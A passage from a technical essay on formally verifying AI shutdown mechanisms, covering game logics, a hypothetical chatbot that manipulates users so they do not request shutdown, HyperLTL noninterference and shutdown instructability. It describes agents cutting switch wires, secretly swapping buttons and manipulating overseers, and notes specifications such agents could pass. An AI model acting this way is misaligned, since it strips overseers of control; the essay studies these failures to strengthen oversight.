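A designer might instead start from the agent's side and require that the agent has no strategy that ends the overseer's ability:

¬⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F ¬⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩F off.

We can call this *no forced loss*. The inner part, ¬⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩F off, is true only at "cut", and the agent can't force the game from "wired" into "cut" because the overseer might press at the same step that the agent tries to cut. No forced loss is therefore true at the start of the game, even though the game violates standing control.

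It is true only because the overseer could shut the agent down at once. If he waits for a single step, the agent may cut the wire during that step, and he then depends on the agent to repair it. He can be sure of keeping control only if he shuts the agent down before it has done anything. Overseers normally let an agent work and intervene when something goes wrong, so a designer should require standing control.

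Alternatively, she can put AG in front of the no-forced-loss formula, which requires it to hold at every reachable state. This is equivalent to standing control in any game. F includes the present moment, so the no-forced-loss formula fails at any state where the overseer has already lost his ability. Conversely, if no such state is reachable, the agent has no strategy for reaching one.

Alur and colleagues describe this contrast in general terms. Even if no component can violate a condition on its own, the condition can still fail. In the three-state game, the overseer has no cutting move and the agent can cut the wire only if the overseer waits, yet the wire may still be cut.

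Whether the no-forced-loss requirement holds also depends on which move takes effect when the overseer presses and the agent cuts at the same step. If the cut did, the agent could force the game into "cut" at the first step, and both requirements would fail. Even assuming that the two move at the same speed may overstate how quickly a human overseer can act compared with a software agent.

Standing control can be too strict when the overseer can disconnect the button himself for maintenance, because his own choice then makes the formula fail. For an agent meant to run indefinitely, the designer could instead require ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩G(running ∧ ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩F off), meaning that the overseer can let the agent run forever without ever losing the ability to stop it. The three-state game fails this test as well, because the overseer has to wait to let the agent run, and the agent may cut the wire while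 he waits.

### Two buttons that look the same

So far the overseer has always known which state the game is in. Suppose instead that his panel has a left and a right button, only one of which works, and that the agent can swap their connections without the overseer seeing it. At each step the overseer presses one button or waits, and the agent swaps the connections or leaves them. Pressing the working button always leads to "off", pressing the other does nothing, and a swap takes effect only at the next step.

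The left button is live in one state and the right button in the other, and pressing the live button works. Under the definition above, ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩F off is therefore true in both states, and standing control holds. But the overseer can't follow the strategy "always press the live button", because the two states look identical to him.

To model this, logicians write *q* ~ *q*′ when a player cannot tell state *q* from state *q*′. They then allow only *uniform* strategies, which choose the same move in both states, so σ(*q*) = σ(*q*′) whenever *q* ~ *q*′. On the two-button panel, a uniform strategy must press left in both states, press right in both, or wait in both, and each option fails in at least one state.

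Definitions of ability that require a uniform strategy can still differ on which states it must succeed from. Suppose the left button is live. "Always press left" is a uniform strategy that would succeed, but the overseer has no reason to prefer it to "always press right". *Playing to Learn, or to Keep Secret* (Tabatabaei and Jamroga, 2023) therefore requires a strategy to succeed from every state that the player considers possible, which makes ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩F off false in both states. *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) counts only the runs from the actual state, so the formula is true in both states, though for a different strategy in each, and the panel passes the check for standing control. An engineer who uses a tool for this kind of check needs to know which definition it implements.

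Memory can make up for missing information. If the agent could not swap the connections, the overseer could press left and then, if the agent was still running, press right. He would have to remember that he had already pressed left. With a memoryless strategy, his choice depends only on what he sees now, so he would press the same button forever.

Against an agent that can swap, even an overseer with perfect memory can't guarantee shutdown. For every sequence of presses, some sequence of swaps makes every press miss the live button. The agent might find that sequence only by luck, but ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩F off is true only if the overseer has a strategy that works against every sequence of swaps. In practice, the overseer could toss a coin before each press to choose a button. He would then hit the live button half the time however the agent swapped, and ten presses would stop it with a probability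 of about 99.9%. Strategies in ATL involve no chance, so the formula doesn't take this option into account.

ATL also limits the information and memory only of the players named inside the operator. Zhang, Song and Chen (2018), in *Making Agents' Abilities Explicit*, point out that the others may still act with full information and perfect memory. If ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩F off holds, the result is conclusive, but if it fails, the reason may be that the model gave the agent knowledge it doesn't have, which is an error on the safe side for an off switch.

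The error is more dangerous in the "no forced loss" formula, whose outer operator refers to the agent. Suppose the agent can cut one of two wires but does not know which one belongs to the switch. No uniform strategy guarantees that it cuts the right one, so the formula can be true even though the agent has an even chance of destroying the switch by accident.

### The cost of checking

*The Impact of Strategies and Information in Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) lists how hard it is to check ATL under each combination of information and memory:

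| | Memoryless strategies | Perfect recall |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect information | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Imperfect information | Δ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup>-complete | undecidable |

With perfect information, the backward search takes time proportional to the size of the game and the length of the formula. The size is the number of combinations of moves across all states. The three-state game has nine combinations, with four in "wired", four in "cut" and one in "off".

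With imperfect information, the backward search gives wrong answers. On the two-button panel, it would add one state because pressing left works there and the other because pressing right works there, without detecting that no uniform strategy does both. *Pretty Good Strategies and Where to Find Them* (2023) reports that there is no straightforward stepwise algorithm of this kind for uniform strategies. A checker has to evaluate each strategy as a whole, and there can be many. An overseer who can distinguish 20 situations and has three moves in each has 3<sup>20</sup>, or about 3.5 billion, memoryless strategies. Δ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup> is the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm could solve if it could call a solver for NP problems, such as finding values that make a logical formula true. Computer scientists know of no polynomial-time algorithm for the hardest problems in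 this class.

When players have imperfect information and perfect recall, no algorithm gives the right answer for every game and formula. Alur and colleagues announced this result, citing unpublished work, and Dima and Ţiplea (2011) proved it formally in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*. They construct a game in which two players can keep a fact true forever exactly when a given Turing machine never halts. According to *Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies* (2013), limiting the players' memory to a bound fixed in advance brings the complexity back down to Δ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup>, but the problem remains undecidable if they can use any finite amount of memory.

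This does not rule out checking an ordinary off switch, because Dima and Ţiplea's proof relies on two players who observe different things and have to coordinate. Berthon and colleagues explain that the problem is decidable if all members of a coalition have the same information, which is trivially true of a single overseer. They also prove it decidable if the players can be ranked so that each observes at least as much as those below. A switch may meet neither condition if two overseers must turn their keys together while watching different screens and unable to talk to each other. Showing both overseers the same information would make the problem decidable again.

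Even a decidable problem can take too much computation to solve exactly. In *Towards Modelling and Verification of Social Explainable AI*, Kurpiewski, Jamroga and Sidoruk (2023) modelled AI modules that gather data, train their own models and pass them around a ring. They added an intruder that either intercepted models or misreported the quality of its own, and asked whether it had a strategy to keep the honest modules' quality below a chosen level. They judged an exact check infeasible because the modules observe only part of the system, so they used an approximation. They describe their results as preliminary.

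For an off switch, two simpler checks can sometimes settle the question. If the overseer cannot force a shutdown even with perfect information, he cannot do so with less. If an engineer can think of a uniform strategy that ought to work, such as pressing both buttons at once on a panel that allows it, checking that one strategy is much easier than searching through all of them.

### Strategy logic

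ATL cannot express what one player could do while another player's strategy stays fixed, because each new ⟨⟨*C*⟩⟩ discards all the strategies chosen before it. Suppose the agent tests the wire by cutting it and always repairs it at the next step. If the overseer finds the wire cut, two presses will shut this agent down. The first has no effect, but the agent repairs the wire during that step, so the second works. Yet ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩F off is still false at "cut", because it requires the overseer to succeed whatever the agent does, even if the agent never repairs the wire.

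Strategy logic solves this by giving strategies names. In the version that Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2011), in *Reasoning About Strategies*, developed, ⟨⟨*x*⟩⟩ means "there is a strategy *x*", *x* means "for every strategy *x*", and (*a*, *x*) means that player *a* follows *x*. A designer can then write

⟨⟨*x*⟩⟩ *z* (agent, *x*) (overseer, *z*) G ⟨⟨*y*⟩⟩ (overseer, *y*) F off.

This means that the agent has some policy *x* such that, whatever strategy *z* the overseer has followed so far, he can at any point switch to a strategy *y* that leads to shutdown while the agent keeps to *x*. The formula is true in the three-state game, because *x* can be the policy of never cutting the wire or the policy of testing and repairing it.

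The drawback is that long formulas can take a very long time to check. Mogavero and colleagues show that checking time is polynomial in the size of the model but non-elementary in the length of the formula, which means that no tower of exponentials of fixed height, such as 2 to the power 2<sup>*n*</sup>, bounds it. The difficulty rises with each alternation between "there is a strategy" and "for every strategy". They also define a restricted version, One-Goal Strategy Logic, in which each temporal goal comes with freshly chosen strategies for all the players. Checking it takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, the same as ATL\*. The formula above falls outside this version because its inner goal reuses the agent's policy *x*.

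A designer might also want to know whether any system could meet all her requirements. In a second paper, *Reasoning about Strategies*, Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2017) prove that this question is undecidable for full strategy logic but decidable for the one-goal version.

If the designer already knows the agent's policy, she can delete the agent's other moves from the model, as with the straight-ahead policy in the gridworld, and check standing control in ATL, so she doesn't need strategy logic. It is useful when she still has to find a policy or wants to prove that none exists.

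### What follows from an inability

Many requirements on an off switch take the form "the agent is unable to …", which ATL expresses by putting ¬ in front of ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩. Wang (2026), in *A Logic of Inability*, studies this negation within Coalition Logic, a simpler relative of ATL that covers a single step. The formula ⟨*C*⟩φ means that the coalition *C* has a joint move that makes φ true in the next state whatever the others do. Wang introduces an operator for ¬⟨*C*⟩φ and proves that it adds no expressive power to Coalition Logic. The paper is useful for its catalogue of the inferences that an inability does and does not support.

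One group of laws concerns the size of the coalition. If a coalition is unable to ensure a result, so is every smaller group within it, but a larger coalition may be able to. If all the players together are unable to ensure a result, it is impossible. These laws explain why the two shutdown requirements can give different results. Standing control requires that the agent and the overseer together be unable to reach a running state where the overseer has lost control, while no forced loss requires only that the agent be unable to ensure this alone. The laws also matter when there are several agents. A proof that neither of two robots can cut the wire alone does not show that they can't do it together, for instance if one has to lift a cover while the other cuts.

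Inabilities are also hard to combine. Suppose a switch works only if both of its wires are intact. The overseer opens one of two routes, and the robot has to take it, breaking the wire that crosses it. The robot cannot ensure that the left wire breaks, because the overseer may open the right route, and likewise it cannot ensure that the right wire breaks. But it will break one of them either way, which disables the switch. Proving the two inabilities separately therefore does not show that the robot cannot disable the switch. That requires proving that the robot cannot ensure that at least one wire breaks, a stronger claim that implies the other two.

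A player may also be unable to guarantee an outcome that the opposing player cannot prevent. Wang's example is the game of matching pennies, which can be restated with buttons. The overseer presses the left or right button, and at the same moment the agent connects one of the two. The overseer may press the connected button or the other one, so the agent cannot guarantee that it will keep running and the overseer cannot guarantee a shutdown. A specification meant to secure the overseer's control should therefore state his ability directly, as standing control does.

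Wang cautions that an inability formula is not a complete safety guarantee, because the harm may still occur under some combination of moves. The framework also does not distinguish a player who has no effective move from one who has such a move but doesn't know it. Because the framework covers only one step, it can miss a loss of control that shows up later. In the three-state game, the agent at "wired" cannot ensure that it will still be running after the next step, but it may use that step to cut the wire.

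Wang also considers a two-sided condition, ¬⟨*C*⟩φ ∧ ¬⟨*C*⟩¬φ, under which a coalition can ensure neither an outcome nor its opposite. With the agent as *C* and shutdown as φ, the agent can satisfy this condition and still influence whether it shuts down. In the button version of matching pennies, the agent can guarantee neither shutdown nor continued running, yet whichever button the overseer presses, the agent's choice of connection decides whether it shuts down.

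## A chatbot that shapes the request to shut it down: influence as a comparison of runs

An agent can influence its shutdown without touching its shutdown button or wiring, by influencing whether anyone asks for it to be shut down. Carey and Everitt illustrate this with an imaginary chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. Some users value the conversation, but others would be better off without it. The chatbot may be able to shape the conversation so that a user doesn't ask it to stop, and if the user asks anyway, it may open a new chat window and carry on.

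Every variable in the model except the user's benefit is 0 or 1. The user's real values are *l*, which is 1 if he values the conversation and 0 if he doesn't, each with probability 1/2. The chatbot chooses *m*, which is 1 if it manipulates him. The user's request, *h*, is 0 if he asks the chatbot to shut down and 1 if he lets it continue. The chatbot then chooses *o*, which determines whether it shuts down (*s* = *o*, where 0 means shutdown). The user's benefit is *u* = *s*(2*l* − 1), which is 0 if the chatbot shuts down. If it keeps running, the benefit is 1 if he values the conversation and −1 if he doesn't.

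The request follows the equation *h* = *m* XOR *l*. XOR, or "exclusive or", gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

| Run | Manipulation *m* | Values *l* | Request *h* | The user asks the chatbot to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | shut down |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | continue |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | continue |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | shut down |

### The same number of requests from the wrong people

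If the chatbot doesn't manipulate users, the half who dislike the conversation ask it to shut down. If it does, only the other half ask. Manipulation therefore changes every user's decision, but the chance of a request is one half either way, so the gap between the highest and lowest chance, the measure of influence used in the gridworld, is zero.

The gap is exactly zero only because the coin is fair. If 60% of users valued the conversation, manipulation would raise the share who request shutdown from 40% to 60%, a gap of 0.2. This would still understate the influence of a chatbot that reverses every user's decision.

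An engineer who knew *l*, what each user really wants, could find the influence with ordinary statistics. Among users who dislike the conversation, the chance of a shutdown request falls from 1 to 0 when the chatbot manipulates them. A company's logs don't contain *l*, but in a model it is a variable that a verifier can hold fixed.

Carey and Everitt call this set of equations a structural causal influence model. A causal influence diagram depicts the model by drawing an arrow into each variable from those it depends on. Each ordinary variable has a function that computes it from its parents in the diagram and from an independent random input. Decision variables, here *m* and *o*, have no function until someone chooses a policy for the agent. To intervene on a variable, the analyst replaces its function with a constant.

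In such a model, the chance of a request stays the same whether the analyst sets *m* to 1 or 0. But with the same outcome of the coin toss, the same user would always have asked for the opposite if *m* had been different. This second result is a counterfactual, and working it out means comparing two runs that share the same coin toss.

### Noninterference

Computer security has needed to compare runs of a program for decades, to show that secret data does not affect what outsiders observe. A program satisfies noninterference if low-security users see the same outputs as they would if high-security users had entered nothing. For an off switch, the agent's behaviour corresponds to the secret input and the overseer's request to the observed output.

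LTL cannot state this, because each of its formulas describes one run. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014) extended LTL to HyperLTL in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*. A HyperLTL formula can refer to several runs by name. It begins with quantifiers, where ∀π means "for every run π" and ∃π means "for some run π". Each later fact is labelled with its run, so *h*<sub>π</sub> means that *h* is 1 on π. The temporal operators move along all the named runs together.

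The chatbot becomes a transition system with a start state and one further state for each row of the table, which repeats forever. Noninterference is then

∀π ∀π′ X((*l*<sub>π</sub> ↔ *l*<sub>π′</sub>) → (*h*<sub>π</sub> ↔ *h*<sub>π′</sub>)).

The formula requires the user to make the same request on any two runs where his values are the same. Runs 1 and 3 violate it because the user dislikes the conversation on both, but asks for shutdown on run 1 and lets the chatbot continue on run 3. Runs 2 and 4 also violate it.

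For a conversation with many turns, an engineer might write G(*l*<sub>π</sub> ↔ *l*<sub>π′</sub>) → G(*h*<sub>π</sub> ↔ *h*<sub>π′</sub>) after the quantifiers. But this compares only runs on which the user's values agree forever, so if the values differ at turn 90, the formula permits manipulation at turn 3. A better version is (*h*<sub>π</sub> ↔ *h*<sub>π′</sub>) W ¬(*l*<sub>π</sub> ↔ *l*<sub>π′</sub>), where W is "weak until". It requires the requests to agree until the values first differ, and to agree forever if the values never differ.

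The engineer also has to keep both values of *m* in the model. In the gridworld, she could check a single policy by deleting the moves it never makes. If she does this for a chatbot that always manipulates, only runs 3 and 4 remain. They belong to users with different values, so no pair conflicts and the formula holds. In this one-step model, every deterministic policy passes this way, even one that works out each user's values and picks whichever *m* stops him from asking for shutdown.

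To judge a single policy, she has to compare it with a chatbot that does nothing. Clarkson and colleagues give a suitable pattern called noninference. Every run must have a matching run in which a dummy value replaces the secret input and everything the observer can see stays the same. If the dummy value is *m* = 0 and both *l* and *h* must stay the same, run 3 must have a matching run with *m* = 0, *l* = 0 and *h* = 1. The table has no such run, so the manipulating policy fails.

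### A definition that the chatbot passes

Security researchers have given the name "noninterference" to many variants, and some of them would approve this chatbot. One variant, generalized noninterference, is meant for systems whose outputs also depend on chance or on choices that the model leaves open. It requires that for any two runs π and π′, some run π″ combines the secret input of π with everything observable on π′:

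∀π ∀π′ ∃π″ G((*m*<sub>π</sub> ↔ *m*<sub>π″</sub>) ∧ (*h*<sub>π′</sub> ↔ *h*<sub>π″</sub>)).

This version lists only *h* as observable, so it requires every *m* to be compatible with every *h*. The table contains all four combinations, so the chatbot passes. If the engineer adds *l* to the observable facts, π″ must also match the user's values. Combining *m* = 1 from run 3 with the rest of run 1 would then require a run with *m* = 1, *l* = 0 and *h* = 0. No such run exists, so the chatbot fails.

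The weaker formula guarantees that nobody who sees only the request can deduce whether the chatbot manipulated the user. The one-time pad, an unbreakable cipher, hides messages in the same way, by combining each bit of the message with a random bit of the key using XOR. Secrecy is useful for a message, but an overseer has no reason to want the agent's manipulation hidden from him. An engineer who takes a definition from the security literature therefore needs to check that it holds the user's values fixed.

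### Why it is not a trace property

In *The Hierarchy of Hyperlogics* (2020), Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues define a trace property as a set of runs and a hyperproperty as a set of sets of runs. A hyperproperty therefore classifies whole systems, so the same run may be acceptable in one system and not in another. *A Temporal Logic for Hyperproperties* (2013) credits the term to Clarkson and Schneider.

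Noninterference is not a trace property. A system containing only run 1 satisfies noninterference, and so does one containing only run 3, because neither has a second run to compare. If noninterference were a trace property, each run would be acceptable on its own, so a system containing both would also satisfy it. But runs 1 and 3 together violate it. Therefore, no test that examines runs one at a time can decide whether a system satisfies noninterference, whatever language the test is written in.

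In the gridworld section, removing a run made the requirement fail, which proved that lasting possibility is not a trace property. That method would not work here, because noninterference begins only with "for every run", and removing runs can never make such a formula fail. This is useful in engineering, where a design usually leaves some choices open and the finished program allows only some of the design's runs. If the design satisfies noninterference, so does the program. The weaker version does not guarantee this. Without run 4, *m* = 1 no longer occurs with *h* = 0, and a system that had passed now fails.

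The two versions also differ in what evidence can refute them. Finite records of two conflicting runs are enough to refute noninterference, provided they include the user's values. For this reason, Clarkson and colleagues class observational determinism, which has the same form, as a safety hyperproperty. They class generalized noninterference as a liveness hyperproperty. No collection of records can refute it, because the missing combination of *m* and *h* might still appear in another run.

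### What CTL and CTL\* can express

CTL is not confined to trace properties, and it can express noninterference for the one-step chatbot by listing the possible values:

(AX(*l* → *h*) ∨ AX(*l* → ¬*h*)) ∧ (AX(¬*l* → *h*) ∨ AX(¬*l* → ¬*h*)).

The first half of the formula requires that users who value the conversation either all let it continue or all ask for shutdown. The second half requires the same of users who don't value it. In the table, each group has one run where the user lets the conversation continue and one where the user asks for shutdown, so both halves are false.

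The same method works for any fixed number of turns, but the lists grow quickly. Over ten turns, *l* and *h* together have 4<sup>10</sup> possible records, just over a million. No finite list can cover a conversation of unlimited length.

Clarkson and colleagues argue that the path quantifiers of CTL\*, a logic that contains both LTL and CTL, cannot relate two paths. In a formula AAφ, each A ranges over the paths from the current state, but the second A's path replaces the first's, so φ describes only the second path. Citing earlier work, they add that even the more expressive modal μ-calculus cannot state some information-flow properties. Finkbeiner and Rabe (2014), in *The linear-hyper-branching spectrum of temporal logics*, likewise write that CTL\* can refer to only one computation path at a time, while HyperLTL and its branching-time relative HyperCTL\* can refer to several.

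The argument about AAφ covers the obvious way of writing the requirement, and a counting argument extends it to every CTL\* formula. Suppose the user's values are fixed and the chatbot decides once, at the start, whether to manipulate him. The model then has two branches, each with a fixed sequence of requests, and noninterference requires the two sequences to be identical. The temporal operators in any CTL\* formula can be unfolded one step at a time. For example, φ U ψ holds now if ψ holds now, or if φ holds now and φ U ψ holds at the next step. So whether a formula with *n* subformulas is true at the start depends only on which subformulas hold at the first state of each branch, and each branch has at most 2<sup>*n*</sup> such patterns.

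There are infinitely many possible sequences of requests, because the user might first ask for shutdown at turn 1, turn 2, turn 3 and so on. Two different sequences, *v* and *w*, must therefore produce the same pattern on the manipulated branch. The formula then has the same truth value whether both branches carry *v*, or the honest branch carries *v* and the manipulated branch carries *w*. Noninterference holds only in the first case, so the formula doesn't express noninterference.

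### Checking two copies at once

An ordinary model checker can still check noninterference if the engineer changes the model instead of the logic. In *self-composition*, she runs two copies of the system in step. Each state of the combined system is a pair of original states, and each run is a pair of original runs. The formula that compared π with π′ now compares copy 1 with copy 2 on a single run, so it is an ordinary LTL formula.

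For the chatbot, the combined system has 17 reachable states: the pair of start states and the 16 pairs of rows. The user's values agree in eight of those 16 pairs, and the requests differ in four of those eight. The checker can return any of these four as a counterexample, such as the path from the two start states to runs 1 and 3.

As with a single copy, if the model is finite, this finite search covers conversations of any length. The main drawback is that pairing squares the number of states. A model with a thousand states has up to a million pairs, and a requirement that compares three runs would involve up to a billion triples.

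A machine-checked proof can use the same construction, with an inductive invariant on pairs of states. Suppose the user makes his request through a separate form that the chatbot cannot alter, after reading only a text that the chatbot did not write. A proof could show that if the two copies start with the same values, the form and the text each stay the same across both copies, whatever the chatbot does in either. The requests then match too, provided that the user responds to nothing else, as the model assumes.

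Self-composition works when all the quantifiers are of the same kind, and checking such formulas takes polynomial time in the size of the system. Generalized noninterference combines "for all runs" with "there is a run", and Clarkson and colleagues observe that self-composition does not seem able to express requirements that mix the two over infinite runs. For each pair of runs, a checker has to decide whether a suitable third run exists, and the answer may depend on how the first two continue. It therefore can't refute the requirement just by finding one bad pair. Standard methods keep track of sets of states instead, and a system with 20 states has more than a million such sets.

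In general, each further switch between "for every" and "there is" can add an exponential to the memory required. Clarkson and colleagues' prototype handled one switch and checked systems of up to ten states in about ten seconds or less, but did not scale to a thousand states. They presented it as a demonstration that such checking is possible.

A designer may also want to know whether any system could satisfy her specification. Coenen and colleagues list this question as undecidable for HyperLTL in general. It is decidable for formulas in which every "there is" comes before every "for every". These formulas include noninterference but not the generalized version. For the off switch, the definition that holds the user's values fixed is therefore also the easier one to check.

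### Shutdown instructability

Noninterference concerns only the request. Carey and Everitt define a broader requirement, *shutdown instructability*, which also covers what happens afterwards. It has three conditions:

- **Obedience:** the condition applied earlier to the parked robot, that the agent shuts down if the analyst sets the request to "shut down".
- **Vigilance:** with probability 1, the human requests shutdown whenever, given what he can observe, he would do better on average if the agent shut down.
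- **Caution:** shutting the agent down would not leave the human worse off than a neutral level of zero on average, *E*[*U*<sub>*S*=0</sub>] ≥ 0, where *U*<sub>*S*=0</sub> is his benefit if the agent shuts down.

The caution condition prevents the agent from making itself indispensable. Without it, an agent could arrange for its shutdown to cause serious harm, and then even a vigilant human would have no reason to request a shutdown.

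An agent that meets all three conditions is *beneficial*, meaning the human's expected benefit is at least zero. The proof divides situations by what the human observes. In situations where shutdown is better for him, a vigilant human requests it and an obedient agent complies, so he gets the benefit of shutdown. In all other situations, letting the agent act is at least as good as shutting it down. Averaging over all situations gives *E*[*U*] ≥ *E*[*U*<sub>*S*=0</sub>] ≥ 0.

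In the chatbot example, caution holds automatically because shutdown is always worth exactly 0. The other two conditions depend on the policy. The table gives the results for the four policies that either manipulate or don't, and then either follow the request or do the opposite:

| Policy | Obedient | Human vigilant | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the user alone, follow the request | yes | yes | ½ |
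| Manipulate, follow the request | yes | no | −½ |
| Leave the user alone, do the opposite | no | yes | −½ |
| Manipulate, do the opposite | no | yes | ½ |

The obedient manipulator shows that obedience is not enough on its own, because it makes users ask for the wrong thing and then does exactly what they ask. The policy in the last row also makes users ask for the wrong thing, but then does the opposite, so it runs for exactly the users who value it. The human counts as vigilant under this policy because a request for shutdown would never have helped him, given how the chatbot responds.

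This last policy serves users as well as the honest one does, but they have no control over it. Suppose a user comes to care only about having his requests followed. He gains 1 if the chatbot keeps running when he wants it to, and loses 1 if it keeps running when he has asked it to stop. The chatbot does the opposite of what he asks, so it runs only when he has told it to stop. Carey and Everitt use such changes of mind to test policies. They call a policy *non-obstructive* if the human does at least as well with it as with an immediate shutdown, even after his values and behaviour change. They prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance exactly when it is non-obstructive for every change that preserves vigilance.

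Shutdown instructability does not rule out all influence. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that an agent could still affect the human's mood, preferences or instructions about other things, if it did enough good to compensate. Their example is an agent that cures cancer but also manipulates people into giving it more computing power. The definition also lets an agent cause its own shutdown, because a vigilant human may request shutdown more often than necessary. A chatbot that insulted all its users until they turned it off would be shutdown instructable, as long as the insults did them no lasting harm. Forbidding this requires a separate condition.

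The definition is also hard to verify because vigilance and caution refer to what is truly good for the human. Carey and Everitt point out that a developer who could specify this precisely could build an agent to maximise it, and would have much less need for instructions. They suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan's merits to keep the human vigilant, or favouring actions with small or reversible effects as a form of caution. It is unclear whether these are close enough, particularly as the definition requires vigilance with probability 1. Obedience does not involve the human's values, but it requires a definition of shutdown, which is not obvious for a system that runs an electricity network or has passed its work to other agents.

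### Influence that an overseer needs

Vigilance and noninterference can conflict. Suppose an agent could either do its job or do something so harmful that its overseer ought to stop it. Vigilance requires the overseer to request shutdown in the harmful case. Noninterference requires that the agent's behaviour make no difference to the request, so the overseer must also request shutdown in the harmless case. A complete ban on influence would therefore make a vigilant overseer useless, because he would always have to switch off any agent capable of such harm.

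It would also forbid honest warnings. If a medical chatbot discovers that it has been recommending the wrong doses, it should report this, even though someone may well shut it down as a result. Thorstad keeps the requirement that an agent not try to prevent shutdown requests but drops the requirement that it avoid causing them, because he does not assume that encouraging shutdown is undesirable when the agent's actions would lead to catastrophe.

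HyperLTL can express a one-sided requirement of this kind, though in terms of effects instead of what the agent tries to do:

∀π ∀π′ X(((*l*<sub>π</sub> ↔ *l*<sub>π′</sub>) ∧ ¬*m*<sub>π′</sub>) → (*h*<sub>π</sub> → *h*<sub>π′</sub>)).

If *m* now stands for any intervention by the agent, the formula means that whenever the user lets the agent continue, he would also have let it continue if it had done nothing. The agent may therefore cause shutdown requests but never prevent them. The XOR chatbot fails because the user lets it continue on run 3 but not on run 1. But the formula allows an agent to frighten people into shutting it down, which is one of the things the ban on causing a press was meant to prevent. It also allows the medical chatbot to stay silent about the wrong doses, since the formula compares what the agent does with what would have happened if it had stayed silent.

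A more precise reply is to permit only particular kinds of influence. Security researchers faced the same problem with password checkers, which have to reveal something about the secret password, namely whether a guess is correct. Their solution is *declassification*, which lists the facts that may flow and forbids everything else. Clarkson and colleagues write this in HyperLTL by adding the permitted fact to the things that must match before two runs are compared. If *r* means that the agent has reported a fault, the requirement becomes

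∀π ∀π′ X(((*l*<sub>π</sub> ↔ *l*<sub>π′</sub>) ∧ (*r*<sub>π</sub> ↔ *r*<sub>π′</sub>)) → (*h*<sub>π</sub> ↔ *h*<sub>π′</sub>)).

The agent may now affect the request only by reporting or not reporting a fault. The XOR chatbot never reports a fault, so it still fails because runs 1 and 3 must match and don't.

This formula doesn't require the report to be true. An agent that wanted to be shut down could report a fault that didn't exist, and one that wanted to continue could conceal a real one. Limiting the amount of information in the report wouldn't help either. Clarkson and colleagues show how to require that a program leak at most *n* bits, by ruling out any set of 2<sup>*n*</sup> + 1 runs with the same public inputs but all different outputs. For *n* = 1, that forbids three different outputs. A shutdown request has only two possible values, so every agent meets this limit, including the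 XOR chatbot, even though that one bit is enough to decide a shutdown.

A duty to inform deals with false and missing reports. *An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements* (Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Siber, 2025) treats explanations as information that must flow, and balances them against information that must stay private. It uses a knowledge operator, K, under which a person knows a fact if it holds on every run that has looked the same to them so far. If *f* means that the agent has a fault, G(*f* → K<sub>user</sub> *f*) requires that the user always know about it. A chatbot that concealed a fault would violate this requirement. If the chatbot's report is the user's only evidence, one that could also report a fault when it had none would also violate it, because the user could not tell a real fault from a false report. Clarkson and colleagues prove that HyperLTL can express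 such statements, so the ban, the exception and the duty to inform can all be written in it.

Together these conditions answer the objection for faults that an engineer can define and the agent can't cause, such as a broken sensor. They don't fully answer it for Thorstad's case, where the agent's own actions would lead to catastrophe. Whether they would depends on what the agent plans to do, so an agent that wanted to be shut down could adopt a dangerous plan and report it truthfully. Someone would also have to define "catastrophe" in the model, which raises again the difficulty Carey and Everitt have with vigilance.

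### Finding the manipulation that mattered

Noninterference applies to a whole system, but an investigator looking into an incident wants to know whether the agent's behaviour was the reason nobody asked for shutdown on one particular run. Finkbeiner and colleagues use a counterfactual definition of temporal causes that varies only the actions of a chosen party and holds everyone else's fixed. A sequence of that party's actions belongs to the cause if the effect occurs on every run that departs from the actual run only at points where that sequence does. The cause shows which actions would have had to change to prevent the effect.

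They illustrate this with a Dutch auction, in which the price falls at every step and the first bidder wins. Bidder 2 bids at the second step and Bidder 1 at the third. Among Bidder 1's own actions, the cause of his loss is that he didn't bid at either of the first two steps. If he sees only his own bids and the auctioneer, he can't know this, because for all he knows Bidder 2 bid at the first step, in which case only a bid at that step could have helped him.

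On run 3 of the chatbot model, the user dislikes the conversation but lets it continue. If the investigator holds the user's values fixed and changes *m* to 0, she gets run 1, where he asks for shutdown, so the manipulation caused the missing request. This answer requires her to model the user's values as somebody's action, such as a move by the environment, so that the definition holds them fixed. If she treats them as unresolved chance, she also has to consider run 4, which has the same manipulation but ends in a request. The effect then no longer follows from *m* = 1, and nothing counts as its cause under the definition. The same choice decided between the strict and generalized versions of noninterference.

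With the values held fixed, the one-step model satisfies noninterference exactly when the chatbot's choice of *m* is never a cause, in this sense, of a request or of its absence. In longer conversations, the causal definition can also identify individual turns. Suppose the chatbot manipulated the user at turns 3 and 17, and either manipulation was enough to stop him from asking for shutdown. If only one were removed, he still wouldn't ask, so neither would count as a cause in a test that varies one action at a time. Under Finkbeiner and colleagues' definition, the cause is that the chatbot manipulated him at turn 3 or at turn 17, and he would have asked for shutdown only in a run with neither manipulation.

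## A neural-network controller: bounded checks and unbounded runs

The models in the last three sections had at most 17 states. A robot controlled by a trained neural network has infinitely many, because its measurements, such as distance and speed, can take any value in a range. A model checker cannot visit these states one at a time, but it can work out exactly what a small network will do over a fixed number of steps. Sometimes an engineer can extend the result to runs of any length.

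### A network in a loop with its environment

*Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) models such a system as an agent and an environment. The agent is a function that takes the environment's state, which is a list of real numbers, and returns an action. A neural network computes this function using rectified linear units (ReLUs), each of which forms a weighted sum *z* of its inputs and outputs max(0, *z*). The environment takes the state and the action and returns a finite set of possible next states, one for each thing that chance or another person might do. The agent has no memory, so it always responds to the same state in the same way.

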